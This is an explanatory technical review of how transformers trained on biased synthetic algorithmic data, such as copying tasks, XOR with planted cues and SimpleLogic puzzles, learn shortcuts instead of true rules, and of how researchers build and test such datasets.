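# Shortcuts and generalisation in transformers trained on algorithmic tasks with biased data

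## What counts as a shortcut on an algorithmic task?

A transformer is a neural network that processes sequences, and most current language models are transformers. An algorithmic task is one whose correct output follows from the input by an exact rule, such as sorting a list, adding two numbers or deducing a conclusion from premises. Transformers can score very well on such tasks without computing the rule, because training examples often contain an easier pattern that gives the same answers. Researchers study this problem mostly with small models and artificial tasks, where they know the pattern or have added it themselves. They want to know how the data, the architecture and the training method affect whether a model learns the rule or something that only agrees with it on the given examples.

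### The parts of a transformer

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) and first tested it on machine translation. A transformer takes a sequence of tokens as input. A token is usually a piece of a word in language tasks, but it can stand for a whole number in a task such as sorting. The network turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and each later layer revises these vectors.

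Attention moves information from one position to another. The network computes a query vector q for the current token, and a key vector k_t and a value vector v_t for each token t it can attend to. The output is a weighted sum of the values, Σ α_t v_t. The weights α_t sum to one and are proportional to exp(q·k_t/√d), where d is the dimension of the query and key vectors, so the tokens whose keys best match the query receive the largest weights. Each layer usually runs several of these computations, called attention heads, in parallel.

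A feed-forward layer follows the attention step. It is a small network that works on each position separately, using the same weights at every position. It can transform the information that attention has brought to a position, but it cannot bring in information from other positions.

Attention matches queries with keys without taking token positions into account. A position encoding supplies that information. In the original design, it is a vector that depends only on the token's position and is added to the token's own vector. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) explains that without a position encoding, the network would treat its input as an unordered bag of words. Some designs learn one vector per position, which limits the input to a length fixed before training. Others compute the vectors from a formula and can in theory handle any length.

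Transformers come in three layouts. A seq2seq (encoder-decoder) transformer has an encoder, in which every position can attend to the whole input, and a decoder, which writes the output one token at a time while attending to the encoder's result and its own earlier output. An encoder-only transformer such as BERT suits tasks whose answer is a single label. A decoder-only transformer such as GPT puts input and output into one sequence and uses a mask so that each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions.

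### Rule, cue and shortcut

Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, use a copying task small enough to work through by hand. Each input contains a marker twice, the second time at the very end, and the correct answer is the token that followed the first marker. With `#` as the marker and letters as ordinary tokens, an input might be

`k d m # q a f c #`

and the answer is `q`. In the training data the stretch of irrelevant tokens before the first marker is always exactly as long as the stretch between the answer and the second marker. If each stretch has ℓ tokens, the input has T = 2ℓ + 3 tokens and the answer stands at position ℓ + 2, which equals (T + 1)/2. That is the middle of the input. Here ℓ is 3, T is 9, and `q` stands fifth.

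The true rule of a task is the rule that gives the correct answer on every valid input. For the copying task, it is "find the earlier marker and copy what came next". An induction head is an attention mechanism that does this by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying the token after it. A cue is a property of the input that correlates with the answer in some data but does not determine it. In the copying task, the cue is the identity of the middle token. Many papers call cues spurious features or statistical features. A shortcut, such as "output the middle token", is a way of answering that works on the training distribution (the procedure that generates the training examples) but fails on other valid inputs.

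Bias strength is the share of examples in which the cue points to the correct answer. It is 100 per cent in the training data of Kawata and colleagues. If one training input in ten instead had stretches of unequal length, bias strength would be about 90 per cent (slightly more, because the middle token would sometimes match the answer by chance). A model that always copied the middle token would then get about 90 per cent of the examples right, and the examples it got wrong would favour the rule somewhat during training. At 100 per cent, the examples themselves do not favour the rule over the shortcut, because both give the same answer on all of them.

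Cues can also be much weaker than this one. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, trained BERT on logic puzzles, each a list of facts and if-then rules with a question about whether some statement follows. In one of their datasets, the number of rules alone helps predict the answer, which is more likely to be yes than no when there are more than 40 rules. Rule count is informative because an extra rule can make a new proof possible but can never invalidate an old one. Counting rules beats guessing but falls far short of solving the puzzles, so a model that scores well on such a task by using cues must combine many of them.

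An in-distribution test uses new examples drawn by the same procedure as the training data. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses examples drawn by a different procedure while the true rule stays the same. For the copying task, an OOD input has stretches of unequal length:

`k # q d m a f c #`

The answer is still `q`, but the middle token is now `m`. Longer inputs are another common OOD test, and researchers call success on them length generalisation.

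An OOD test depends on the rule staying the same. Zhang and colleagues use this condition to argue that the correct reasoning function does not depend on how the puzzles are sampled, so a model that had learned it would keep its accuracy when the sampling changed. A large drop in accuracy therefore shows that the model does not compute the rule on all valid inputs, but it does not show what the model computes instead.

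### Memorising, using a cue, computing the rule

People often confuse two ways a model can fail to learn a rule. It may have memorised its training examples and their answers, or it may have learned a cue that also works on new examples. The copying task distinguishes between these two failures.

| What the model does | An input from training | A new input, equal stretches | A new input, unequal stretches |
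|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls stored examples | correct | a guess, right about 1 time in 26 | a guess, right about 1 time in 26 |
| Copies the middle token | correct | correct | wrong, except by luck |
| Applies the true rule | correct | correct | correct |

An ordinary held-out test corresponds to the middle column of results. It exposes the memoriser and passes the cue user.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) draws the same distinctions for neural networks in general. Some solutions fit only the training data, some also work on new data from the same source, and only some of those still work on data from a different source. In the paper's toy example, a network learns to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners.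 A plain three-layer network learned the locations. It did very well on new pictures of the same sort, but did no better than random guessing once location no longer predicted the shape. The network could also have classified the training pictures by shape, or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller, and no test on similar pictures could have shown which of the three rules it had learned.

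Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution for pictures depends on the observer, and that for complex problems nobody can write it down. The designers of an algorithmic task can write it down, so what counts as correct is not in dispute. A shortcut can still be a reasonable solution given the training data. When bias strength is 100 per cent, copying the middle token gives wrong answers only on inputs that were absent from training.

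Memorising is usually the easier of the two failures to exclude. With 26 letters, there are 26⁷, or about 8 billion, copying inputs of length nine. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) trained their models on at most a million sequences of length 100, while even a two-symbol alphabet allows about 10³⁰. Under these conditions, a high score on fresh inputs cannot come from a lookup table, but it could still come from either a cue or the rule.

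The two failures can also occur together. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024) describes a simple classification problem in which the spurious feature is right for a majority of the training examples. The model learns that feature first, and in one scenario it then shifts to the feature that really determines the class. In another scenario, each example also has input dimensions of its own, which the model uses to memorise the minority. Its training loss then reaches zero, so it has no remaining errors that would lead it to learn the real feature. On the copying task with a bias strength of 95 per cent, such a model would score 100 per cent on its training set and about 95 per cent on fresh inputs, but would fail nearly all new inputs with unequal stretches.

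A model that relies on a cue makes a particular kind of mistake, which helps to identify it. On `k # q d m a f c #`, a model that copies the middle token outputs `m`, whereas one that guesses could output anything. Kawata and colleagues counted how often trained models made this mistake, and how often they made another that the paper's theory predicts, outputting the token at the position where the answer stood in the shortest training inputs. Both mistakes occurred in a one-layer model and in a more conventional three-layer one, and both became rarer as the training inputs varied more in length. The paper also proves this dependence on length variation for the one-layer model.

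Some shortcuts don't rely on an identifiable cue. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers to sort lists of 16 different whole numbers, with new random lists at every step. All the models they compared sorted such lists perfectly. In some models, the researchers could remove the second attention layer without losing any accuracy. Those models could not sort even a short run of consecutive numbers, whereas the models that needed both layers could. Random lists of 16 almost never consist of consecutive numbers, so in-distribution accuracy did not reveal the defect. The defect matters a great deal in longer lists from the same range, where the numbers are closer together. Although nobody planted a cue, the single-layer solution fits the definition of a shortcut because it works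 on the training distribution and fails on other valid inputs.

Attention weights tend to spread more thinly as the input grows, so a model could have learned the right procedure and still need some readjustment at larger sizes. Davidovich and Ringel (2026), in *Algorithmic Task Capture, Computational Complexity, and Inductive Bias of Infinite Transformers*, propose a criterion that allows for this. A transformer "captures" a task if, for any small error rate, there is a size T₀ such that, after training on a fixed number of examples of size up to T₀, it can reach that error rate at any larger size T with only C·log(T/T₀) further examples, where C is a constant. Each doubling of the size therefore requires the same number of extra examples. If that number grew as a power of T, we could not distinguish readjustment from learning the task again. In their experiments, transformers met the criterion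 for induction-head copying and sorting, but not for finding shortest paths in a graph. The criterion is more lenient than a plain OOD test because it permits some retraining and requires success on only most inputs, whereas the true rule by definition succeeds on all of them.

### Shortcuts that can be exactly right

Liu and colleagues use the word "shortcut" differently, to mean any solution whose depth grows more slowly than the input length T. Such a solution may give the correct answer on every input of that length. They study machines that read a sequence one symbol at a time and update a state at each step. To decide whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s, for example, such a machine flips a bit at every 1, and a string of length T takes T steps. A transformer can do this with far fewer layers. One attention layer computes the proportion of 1s in the whole string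 at once, and the feed-forward layer turns this into "odd" or "even".

The two meanings are connected in practice. A feed-forward layer that must distinguish odd counts from even ones learns to do so only for counts that occur in training. If each symbol in a string of 100 is a 1 with probability one half, nearly all counts fall between 35 and 65, and a string with ninety 1s will practically never occur in training. Liu and colleagues found that accuracy fell as the proportion of 1s moved away from one half, which is what partly learned counting would produce. The fault lay in the coverage of the counts, since a shallow solution is not faulty in itself. A paper that reports "shortcuts" in this computational sense is therefore not, by that alone, reporting reliance on a cue.

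### Why the tasks are synthetic

The designer of a synthetic task chooses the cues and their bias strengths, whereas in natural text nobody knows a cue's bias strength and usually nobody has a full list of the cues. For example, the copying task can have equal stretches in all training inputs, in 90 per cent of them, or only as often as chance produces them, with everything else held constant. Because the rule is known, a short program can generate as many inputs as the experiment needs and label any input, even an unusual one. Davidovich and Ringel add that algorithmic problems come in any size and that computer scientists already know how much computation many of them require.

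Noise in ordinary training is another practical reason to use synthetic tasks. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) reports that when academic groups train models of 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of ordinary text, changing the random initialisation or the order of the data can shift benchmark accuracy by 2 to 4 percentage points. Many of the differences between architectures that these groups hope to measure are no larger than that. He compares synthetic tasks to the frictionless planes of physics, which are understood to be idealisations.

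Algorithmic tasks are less realistic than natural-language ones, and researchers in the field mostly acknowledge this. *Directional Optimization Asymmetry in Transformers* (2025) presents a benchmark that "intentionally trades realism for control". The benchmark uses random character strings with no grammar or meaning and a single model size of about 124 million parameters, and the paper describes extrapolation to natural-language tasks as inappropriate. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) also found that small transformers trained from scratch behaved differently from large pretrained language models on the same families of tasks. Results from small transformers therefore partly reflect their narrow training data.

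Allen-Zhu regards copying and simple recall as too shallow to test an architecture, since small networks with few layers solve them easily. That seems right for ranking architectures by how well they reason, but an easy task is an advantage when the aim is to find out which of two known mechanisms a network has learned. He also avoids length generalisation as a yardstick because it varies so much with the random seed. Gatmiry and colleagues found the same sensitivity. When the order of the training data was held fixed, the initial weights alone determined which sorting method a model learned. One training run is therefore weak evidence about what an architecture or a dataset tends to produce.

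## How is a known bias built into the training data?

A bias can enter synthetic data in four ways. The designer may add a cue that agrees with the answer at a chosen rate. The sampling procedure may unintentionally introduce a statistic that correlates with the answer. The training inputs may vary so little that several rules fit them equally well. Some tokens, lengths or levels of difficulty may be far more common than others. A dataset can contain more than one of these biases.

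### Adding a cue at a chosen rate

Exclusive or (XOR) is about the smallest task that allows this. Its input is two bits, and the answer is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Neither bit alone carries any information about the answer. To add a cue, the designer draws the two bits at random, computes the answer y, and appends a third bit b, which equals y with probability β and has the opposite value otherwise. The bias strength is then

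β = P(b = y | y),

the probability that the cue points to the correct answer, given what that answer is. The same program also produces the tests. Setting β to 0.5 gives a balanced test, in which the cue carries no information, and setting it to 0 gives a conflict test, in which the cue always points to the wrong answer.

If the program plants the cue with probability p and otherwise picks its value at random, the bias strength β will be higher than p, because some of the random picks will also match the answer. With k equally likely values, β is p + (1 − p)/k, so on XOR a planting rate of 0.8 gives a bias strength of 0.9. The answers should also be balanced. Suppose β is 0.8 for both answers of a yes-or-no task, but nine answers in ten are yes. When the cue points to no, the answer is no only 31 per cent of the time, so the cue is much less useful than it would be with balanced answers.

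Some papers report the complement, 1 − β. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) defines it as the rate of bias-conflicting examples, which a learner can use to avoid relying on the cue. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses XOR data with an added linear cue (one that a weighted sum of the inputs can detect, unlike XOR itself). It proves that the cue dominates when the correlation is as strong as possible. The proof concerns a two-layer network without attention, so it does not apply directly to transformers. However, a small vision transformer behaved similarly in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026). It named shapes with 100 per cent accuracy when texture matched shape and 4 per cent when the two conflicted.

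### Leaks from the sampling procedure

Training data may contain a cue even when its designer adds none. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (Vompa and Tammet, 2026) uses a logic-puzzle generator that Zhang and colleagues devised. The generator chooses the number of propositions, n, then draws the number of rules uniformly from 0 to 4n and the number of facts uniformly from 0 to n. Each rule has one to three premises and one conclusion. The generator picks these at random, along with the facts and the proposition to be proved (the query). To label the puzzle, it applies the rules to the known facts until nothing new follows, then checks whether the query is among the results.

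This procedure produces the link between rule count and answer that Zhang and colleagues noticed, even though every step looks neutral. Vompa and Tammet measured a correlation of 0.28 for this link, and a stronger one of 0.43 between the answer and the number of times the query occurs in the puzzle.

Balancing the data can leave a bias in place. Random puzzles mostly have short proofs, so designers sample more of the deep ones. For a provable query, depth is the length of the shortest proof. An unprovable query has no proof, so its depth depends on which search procedure the designer uses. Earlier work measured it by searching backwards from the query. According to Vompa and Tammet, this left most unprovable puzzles shallow when searched forwards from the facts, so forward depth still helped to predict the answer. They balanced the unprovable puzzles by forward depth instead.

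In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024), a transformer was trained to predict whether two nodes were connected in a random graph with 24 nodes and 24 edges. Half the pairs were connected, and the distances between connected nodes were spread evenly from one to four steps. The model reached about 80 per cent accuracy on new graphs, but further tests showed that it relied on the number of edges at the two nodes. A node with many edges is more likely to belong to a large connected part of the graph, and balancing the answers and distances had not removed that correlation.

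### Training data that fit several rules

A few training examples can fit more than one rule. If f(3) = 6, for instance, f(4) could be 7 (add three), 8 (double) or 6 (always answer six). In *What They Do When in Doubt*, Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020) built four tasks with this kind of ambiguity. They trained small seq2seq models on a few examples that fitted at least two rules, then tested them on inputs where the rules disagreed. Since the training data don't favour any one rule, the models' answers show their inductive bias, meaning a learner's tendency to generalise in one way when the data allow several.

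They compared transformers with two older kinds of network, LSTMs and convolutional networks. An LSTM reads a sequence one token at a time and updates an internal memory, and a convolutional network combines neighbouring tokens through a sliding window. They trained each network 100 times with different random seeds. The percentages below are the shares of runs that followed a rule on every test input.

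| Training data | Competing rules | Transformer | LSTM with attention | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One example: l copies of `a` give l copies of `b` | Match the input length, or always output l | Always output l | Leaned to a fixed output at l = 10; matched the length in 99% of runs at l = 40 | Always output l |
| One example: l copies of `a` give 2l copies of `b` | Add l, double, or always output 2l | Always output 2l | Fixed output at l = 5; doubled in 98% of runs at l = 20 | Always output 2l |
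| Four strings of nine symbols, such as `aaaabaaaa`, which gives `b` | Output the middle symbol, or output the fifth | Middle in 69% | Middle in 30% | Fifth in 100% |
| 40 single-symbol translations, and 36 of the symbols also after the word "thrice" | Output the translation three times, or ignore "thrice" | Ignored it in 82% | Neither rule consistently | Three times in 75% |

Kharitonov and Chaabouni call the middle-symbol rule hierarchical, because it treats the string as nested pairs around a centre, and they call the fifth-symbol rule linear. Their main finding for transformers was that they favoured the hierarchical rule.

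Counting the runs that follow a rule perfectly gives no information when every run makes a few mistakes. Kharitonov and Chaabouni therefore added a measure called description length. They first train the model on the ambiguous examples. They then label the test inputs according to one candidate rule and present them in small batches. Before each batch, they record how improbable the model finds the labels, and afterwards they retrain it with that batch included. Apart from a constant, the total is

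L = −Σ log p_{t−1}(y_t | x_t),

where p_{t−1} is the probability given by the model trained on everything before step t. A label that the model expects with near certainty adds almost nothing, and one with probability one half adds 0.69. A low total means that the rule is close to what the model would have done anyway, or that it picks up the rule quickly. LSTMs without attention show why this is useful. Only 5 per cent of their runs followed the middle-symbol rule perfectly, and none followed the fifth-symbol rule. Their description lengths were 31 and 62, which is a clear preference for the middle symbol. For transformers the figures were 5 and 35.

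Changing the size of the networks reversed these preferences in only 3 of 136 settings, but their strength varied much more. Transformers followed the middle-symbol rule in every run with larger token vectors, but in only 5 per cent of runs without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

The bigger problem was that nobody had listed the rule of outputting the rarer symbol. *Inductive Bias Is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Wilson and Frank, 2023) pointed out that the middle symbol was also the rarer one in every test string that could separate the two listed rules, so a model that output the rarer symbol would have looked hierarchical. Wilson and Frank repeated the experiment with the rarer symbol in other places. In `abaaa`, for example, the middle and fifth symbols are both `a`, while the rarer symbol is `b`. In this test, 79 per cent of the transformers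 output the rarer symbol every time and none followed the middle-symbol rule throughout, which showed that the supposed preference for hierarchy was a preference for counting.

Wilson and Frank then varied the training data. They first used 40 symmetric strings with lengths from 3 to 11, each length equally common, and all the architectures leaned towards counting. Next they generated strings by a process that adds another layer of nesting with probability p = 0.5 and otherwise stops. A string with k layers then has probability p^k(1 − p), so short strings are much more common than long ones. LSTMs and convolutional networks shifted towards the middle-symbol rule. Transformers did not, and 95 per cent of them still counted on every test input. However, in the set with equally common lengths, the middle symbol was also the rarer one whenever a string contained both symbols. Counting never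 gave a wrong answer on those data, so the result does not show that transformers would keep counting if some training examples contradicted it.

The "thrice" task had a different flaw, which was that its test set could be too small. The test used only the symbols that had not followed "thrice" in training, so 36 training examples left four test inputs, and a network could easily agree perfectly with a pattern. With about 50 test inputs in every condition, Wilson and Frank found that only 3 of 300 convolutional networks followed a single pattern throughout, and no network of any other type did.

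Wilson and Frank also trained the networks on SCAN, a benchmark that translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. When "jump" appeared only on its own in training, the networks mostly failed on commands that combined it with other words. When it also appeared in combinations, but never as something to be done twice or thrice, all the architectures translated most of the missing commands correctly. They did worse when "jump" came directly before "twice" or "thrice", although these commands are simpler than the rest. Wilson and Frank suggest that this is because these word pairs never appeared in training, while nearly every other possible pair did. This explanation is tentative, but the difference in results between the two training sets is large. A claim that an architecture prefers some kind of rule should therefore specify the training distribution and which rules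 the test could distinguish.

### Skewed lengths and frequencies

Training data may include every kind of example but too few of some kinds. The easiest skew to program is in token frequency. In the copying task, the designer can rank the 26 letters and draw each with probability proportional to one over its rank. The most common letter is then the answer about 26 per cent of the time and the rarest about 1 per cent, so always guessing the most common letter works much better than chance.

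The difficulty of training examples can also be skewed, often by accident. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov et al. (2024) trained six-layer transformers to find the next step on a path through a graph with one-way edges. Their simple generator puts the nodes in a row and gives each new node between one and four incoming edges from earlier nodes. It then picks a start and a goal at random, and discards the example if no path connects them. An example's lookahead is the number of steps the model must search to tell the right branch from the wrong ones. With this generator, examples become exponentially rarer as the lookahead increases. In graphs with 41 nodes, most examples need a lookahead of one or two, and lookaheads above six practically never occur. A model trained on 883 million examples had low accuracy at a lookahead of five, even though its training data included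 such cases.

Zavoral, Variš and Bojar (2024), in *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability*, studied an extreme skew in which most lengths never occur. They trained one-layer seq2seq transformers to copy strings of `a` and `b`, flip every letter to the other one, and reverse the strings. In one version, all training strings had between 31 and 40 letters. In a padded version, the model also had to fill its output with other symbols to a length of exactly 70.

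Zavoral and colleagues used several error indicators rather than only marking outputs right or wrong. They checked whether the edited string was too short or too long, and whether it was correct up to the point where it stopped. For the padded version, they also checked whether the padding had the right form and whether the total length was right.

All the models failed almost at once on strings longer than those in training. For copying and flipping, though, the indicators showed that the output was usually correct until it stopped too early, which could not be seen from an accuracy score of zero. On shorter strings, models trained only to copy or only to flip were often entirely correct. Reversal also failed on shorter strings, but these models had one layer, and a hand-built transformer for reversal needs two, according to earlier theoretical work.

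In the padded version, a model given a short test string cannot produce both a familiar amount of padding and the correct total length of 70. Training strings of 31 to 40 letters need 30 to 39 padding symbols, whereas a test string of 10 letters needs 60. Models often copied the short string correctly and then stopped padding too early, and this became more common later in training. Zavoral and colleagues conclude that their transformers learned the editing operation together with structural facts such as segment length, and often kept to the structure when the two conflicted. The correct beginnings of the outputs for long strings support this view. The authors suggest blocking the stop symbol to see whether a model would continue correctly, which would be a more direct test.

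### Controls when generating data

Changing the generator can remove some leaks. Saparov and colleagues built a second set of graphs in which every lookahead was equally common. They began with a chain from start to goal and added other branches at the start. These steps alone would have created a new cue, because the start would have been the only node without an incoming edge and every other node would have had exactly one. They therefore added a chain leading into the start and more randomly connected nodes, and shuffled the node labels. A model trained on these graphs was almost perfect on all the test distributions, including graphs from the simple generator.

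Pairing examples is an alternative when the leak is hard to remove at its source. For each logic puzzle, Vompa and Tammet made a nearly identical one with the opposite answer. To make a query unprovable, their program removes facts or rules until the proof no longer works, and adds others to keep the counts similar. To make a query provable, it adds one rule that completes a proof and removes another with the same conclusion. In the combined data, the answer's correlation with the number of rules fell from 0.28 to 0.02, and its correlation with the number of occurrences of the query fell from 0.43 to 0.08.

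The altered puzzles alone had correlations of −0.25 and −0.30, so the cues cancel out only in the mixture. A model that could tell altered puzzles from original ones could still use the cues. Vompa and Tammet acknowledge that more complex structural cues remain. The pairs raised accuracy on differently generated puzzles by about 7 percentage points when the models also learned from written-out proofs, but gave no clear benefit on puzzles of the same size and depth without the proofs.

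*How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) designed its logic puzzles around such controls from the start. Each puzzle normally has four candidate conclusions, and exactly one follows from the given statements. The program builds a proof for each candidate by working backwards from the conclusion, using new predicates at every step so that no second proof exists. It then breaks three of the four proofs. Depending on the logic, it either deletes one statement from each or reverses part of that statement, for example by changing "Alice is a cat" to "Alice is not a cat".

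The program chooses the corrupted statement at random from the whole proof. If it always deleted the last rule, the correct candidate would usually be the only one that appeared as the conclusion of any rule, and a model could find it without following a proof. In the simplest logic, a proof of depth 12 consists of 12 rules and one fact, so random choice deletes the last rule for only one wrong candidate in 13. The program also adds up to five distracting rules. Some of these have a conclusion that is already in the puzzle but a premise that nothing supports, which makes the presence of a rule even less useful for identifying the correct candidate.

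The program also controls for wording and order. For every puzzle, it assigns new names to the individuals and random five-letter strings to the predicates, so no word can become associated with an answer. It shuffles the given statements and the candidates. In logics with negation, it also negates statements at random throughout the proof, so that the word "not" does not mark corrupted statements.

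Wang and colleagues used Z3, an automatic theorem prover, to check the labels on 1,000 puzzles from every configuration, and all of them passed. This check detects wrong answers but not cues, because a cue can be present even when every answer is correct. To find a cue, a designer has to measure how well simple properties of the finished puzzles predict the answer, as Vompa and Tammet did with their rule counts.

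## Can a model score near 100% without learning the rule?

A model can score near 100% without learning the rule. For example, in 2022 Zhang and colleagues trained BERT on logic puzzles in which the number of rules in a puzzle helps to predict its answer. BERT solved nearly all new puzzles from the same generator, but did little better than guessing on the deepest puzzles from a different one. This is an early result on a model that is small by today's standards, and later experiments on the same puzzles support a narrower conclusion than the original one.

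### The puzzles and the true rule

SimpleLogic is Zhang and colleagues' collection of logic puzzles. Each puzzle uses between 5 and 30 propositions such as "Alice is shiny", with adjectives from a list of 150. It contains some propositions given as facts, up to 120 rules with one to three premises each, and a query, which is the proposition to be tested. The correct answer is "true" if the query follows from the facts and rules, and "false" if it does not. All sentences have the same form and the ordinary meanings of the adjectives play no part, so a solver needs no outside knowledge. Van den Broeck (2023), one of the study's authors, puts the number of possible puzzles at about 10³⁶⁰ in the talk *AI can learn from data. But can it learn to reason?*

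The true rule is forward chaining, the procedure that also labels the puzzles. Each round adds the conclusions of all rules whose premises are already known, and the procedure stops when the query appears or nothing new follows. One of the published puzzles has more than 60 rules. Its facts are that Alice is shiny, tender and lonely, and its query is whether she is dull.

- Round 1: shiny implies tame (as does lonely), and tender implies both hypocritical and homely.
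- Round 2: tame implies friendly, lonely and hypocritical together imply perfect, and homely implies both helpless and proud.
- Round 3: friendly implies dull, so the answer is "true".

This puzzle has depth 3 because the query appears in the third round. SimpleLogic puzzles go up to depth 6. Most of the facts that forward chaining derives here are irrelevant to the query, but a solver cannot identify them in advance. If the query had been whether Alice is plain, the answer would have been "false", since "plain" is not among the facts and no rule concludes it.

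### BERT has enough capacity

Zhang and colleagues proved, by constructing the weights, that a BERT model with n layers can solve every SimpleLogic puzzle of depth up to n − 2. If such a model fails on these puzzles, the reason is therefore not that it is too small to represent forward chaining.

The first layer turns each rule into a vector with slots for three premises and a conclusion. Each slot holds a signature identifying the proposition and a number indicating whether it is proven. If a rule has fewer than three premises, dummy premises that are always true fill the empty slots. A fact becomes a rule whose premises are all dummies.

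Each of the following layers carries out one round of forward chaining. Three attention heads, one for each premise, find the places where the same proposition appears as a conclusion and copy its truth value. The copied value lies between 0.8 and 1 if the proposition is proven, and between 0 and 0.2 if it is not. The feed-forward layer adds the three values to get s and sets the truth value of the conclusion to

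10 · [ReLU(s − 2.3) − ReLU(s − 2.4)],

where ReLU(x) equals x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. With three proven premises, s is at least 2.4 and the result is exactly 1. With an unproven premise, s is at most 2.2 and the result is 0. The small inaccuracies of attention therefore disappear in every round instead of building up.

The standard BERT model has 12 layers, which is enough for ten rounds. Zhang and colleagues programmed the construction, and it solved all puzzles up to depth 10. But the theorem does not guarantee that training will find these weights, or keep them if it starts from them. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) reports that Van den Broeck started with a transformer whose weights solved a logic problem exactly, and showed that ordinary training on examples of the problem can destroy that solution.

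### Two generators for the same puzzles

Drawing puzzles uniformly from SimpleLogic would be little use, because more than 99.99 per cent of them would have 30 propositions and 120 rules. Zhang and colleagues used two other methods. One of them, Rule-Priority (RP), draws a random puzzle first and then works out the answer. Vompa and Tammet later reused this generator.

Label-Priority (LP) starts with the answers, arranging the propositions in levels and randomly labelling each one true or false. For every proposition above the lowest level, it adds a rule whose premises come from the level below and share the proposition's label. It then adds random rules, but rejects any that would derive a false proposition from true premises. The facts are the true propositions on the lowest level. LP puzzles therefore have an orderly structure among the random rules, which RP puzzles lack.

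According to Zhang and colleagues, either generator can produce any puzzle in SimpleLogic, and forward chaining solves them all. They drew 80,000 puzzles of each depth from each generator and trained a BERT model on each dataset. They trained another model on a mixture of the two and tested it on LP*, a version of LP with more alternative proofs. The table gives the accuracy in per cent at each depth.

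| Depth | Trained on RP, tested on RP | Trained on RP, tested on LP | Trained on LP, tested on LP | Trained on LP, tested on RP | Trained on both, tested on both | Trained on both, tested on LP* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 97.3 | 99.9 | 98.1 |
| 1 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 66.9 | 99.9 | 97.2 |
| 2 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 99.9 | 53.0 | 99.8 | 92.5 |
| 3 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 99.9 | 54.2 | 99.4 | 80.3 |
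| 4 | 98.3 | 90.4 | 99.7 | 59.5 | 98.8 | 65.8 |
| 5 | 97.5 | 75.0 | 99.7 | 65.6 | 98.1 | 55.6 |
| 6 | 95.5 | 57.3 | 99.0 | 69.2 | 95.6 | 55.2 |

The model trained on LP had the highest in-distribution scores, but on RP it often failed when the proof needed only one rule. Training on both generators did not solve the problem, since accuracy fell to 55.2 per cent on the deepest LP* puzzles.

Enström, Kjellberg and Johansson (2024), in *Reasoning in Transformers*, repeated the main experiment and found the same overall pattern, but some individual figures were very different. Their LP-trained model scored 92.5 per cent on RP puzzles of depth 1, against 66.9 in the original, and their RP-trained model scored 50.0 per cent on LP at depth 6, against 57.3. Small differences between cells in the table should therefore carry little weight.

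Enström and colleagues also noticed that "false" answers become more common at greater depths, and that one of their LP-trained models answered "false" too often on deep puzzles. A similar tendency could explain why the LP-trained BERT was more accurate on RP at depth 6 than at depth 2, which would be odd for a model carrying out proofs.

### Why covering every puzzle is not enough

Zhang and colleagues call their result a paradox, partly because each training distribution covers all of SimpleLogic, meaning that every puzzle has some chance of being drawn. But a dataset of 560,000 puzzles contains almost none of the 10³⁶⁰ possible puzzles.

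György and colleagues show that such coverage does not guarantee that a model has learned the rule. Suppose a model has to decide whether one 50-bit number is at least as large as another, but learns to check whether it is strictly larger. The two rules disagree only when the numbers are equal, which happens in one out of 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) random pairs, so the model would get practically every random test right.

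They also prove that if two candidate rules disagree on a share d of the inputs, any learner with fewer than 1/(2d) random training examples has at least a 1/4 chance of failing to identify at least one of the two rules. In the 50-bit case, this threshold is more than 500 trillion examples.

A model can therefore score near 100% using a wrong rule, even when the training distribution leaves nothing out. In SimpleLogic, the next step was to find out what the model had learned instead.

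### Why the number of rules predicts the answer

Adding a rule to a puzzle never invalidates an existing proof, so a randomly chosen query is more likely to be provable when the puzzle has more rules. In RP, the answer is "true" for 49.9 per cent of puzzles with 38 rules and 92.7 per cent of those with 80.

The same reasoning applies to facts. Long rules have the opposite effect, because a rule with three premises is harder to apply than a rule with one. Zhang and colleagues combine these quantities into what they call the branching factor:

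(number of facts + total number of propositions in all rules) / (number of facts + number of rules).

A higher branching factor makes the answer "true" less likely. Similar links between a puzzle's features and its answer also exist in LP and in uniformly drawn puzzles, but their exact form differs, so a model that has learned how rule count relates to the answer in RP will misjudge some LP puzzles.

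Zhang and colleagues conclude that such cues are inherent in logical reasoning and will appear in any dataset not built to avoid them. They add that cues can be combined endlessly into new ones, so no list of them can be complete.

### Balancing the number of rules

To test whether BERT used the number of rules, Zhang and colleagues built a version of RP in which this number no longer predicted the answer. They set three criteria:

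- for every number of rules, half of the answers should be "true"
- each number of rules should remain as common as before
- the dataset should remain the same size.

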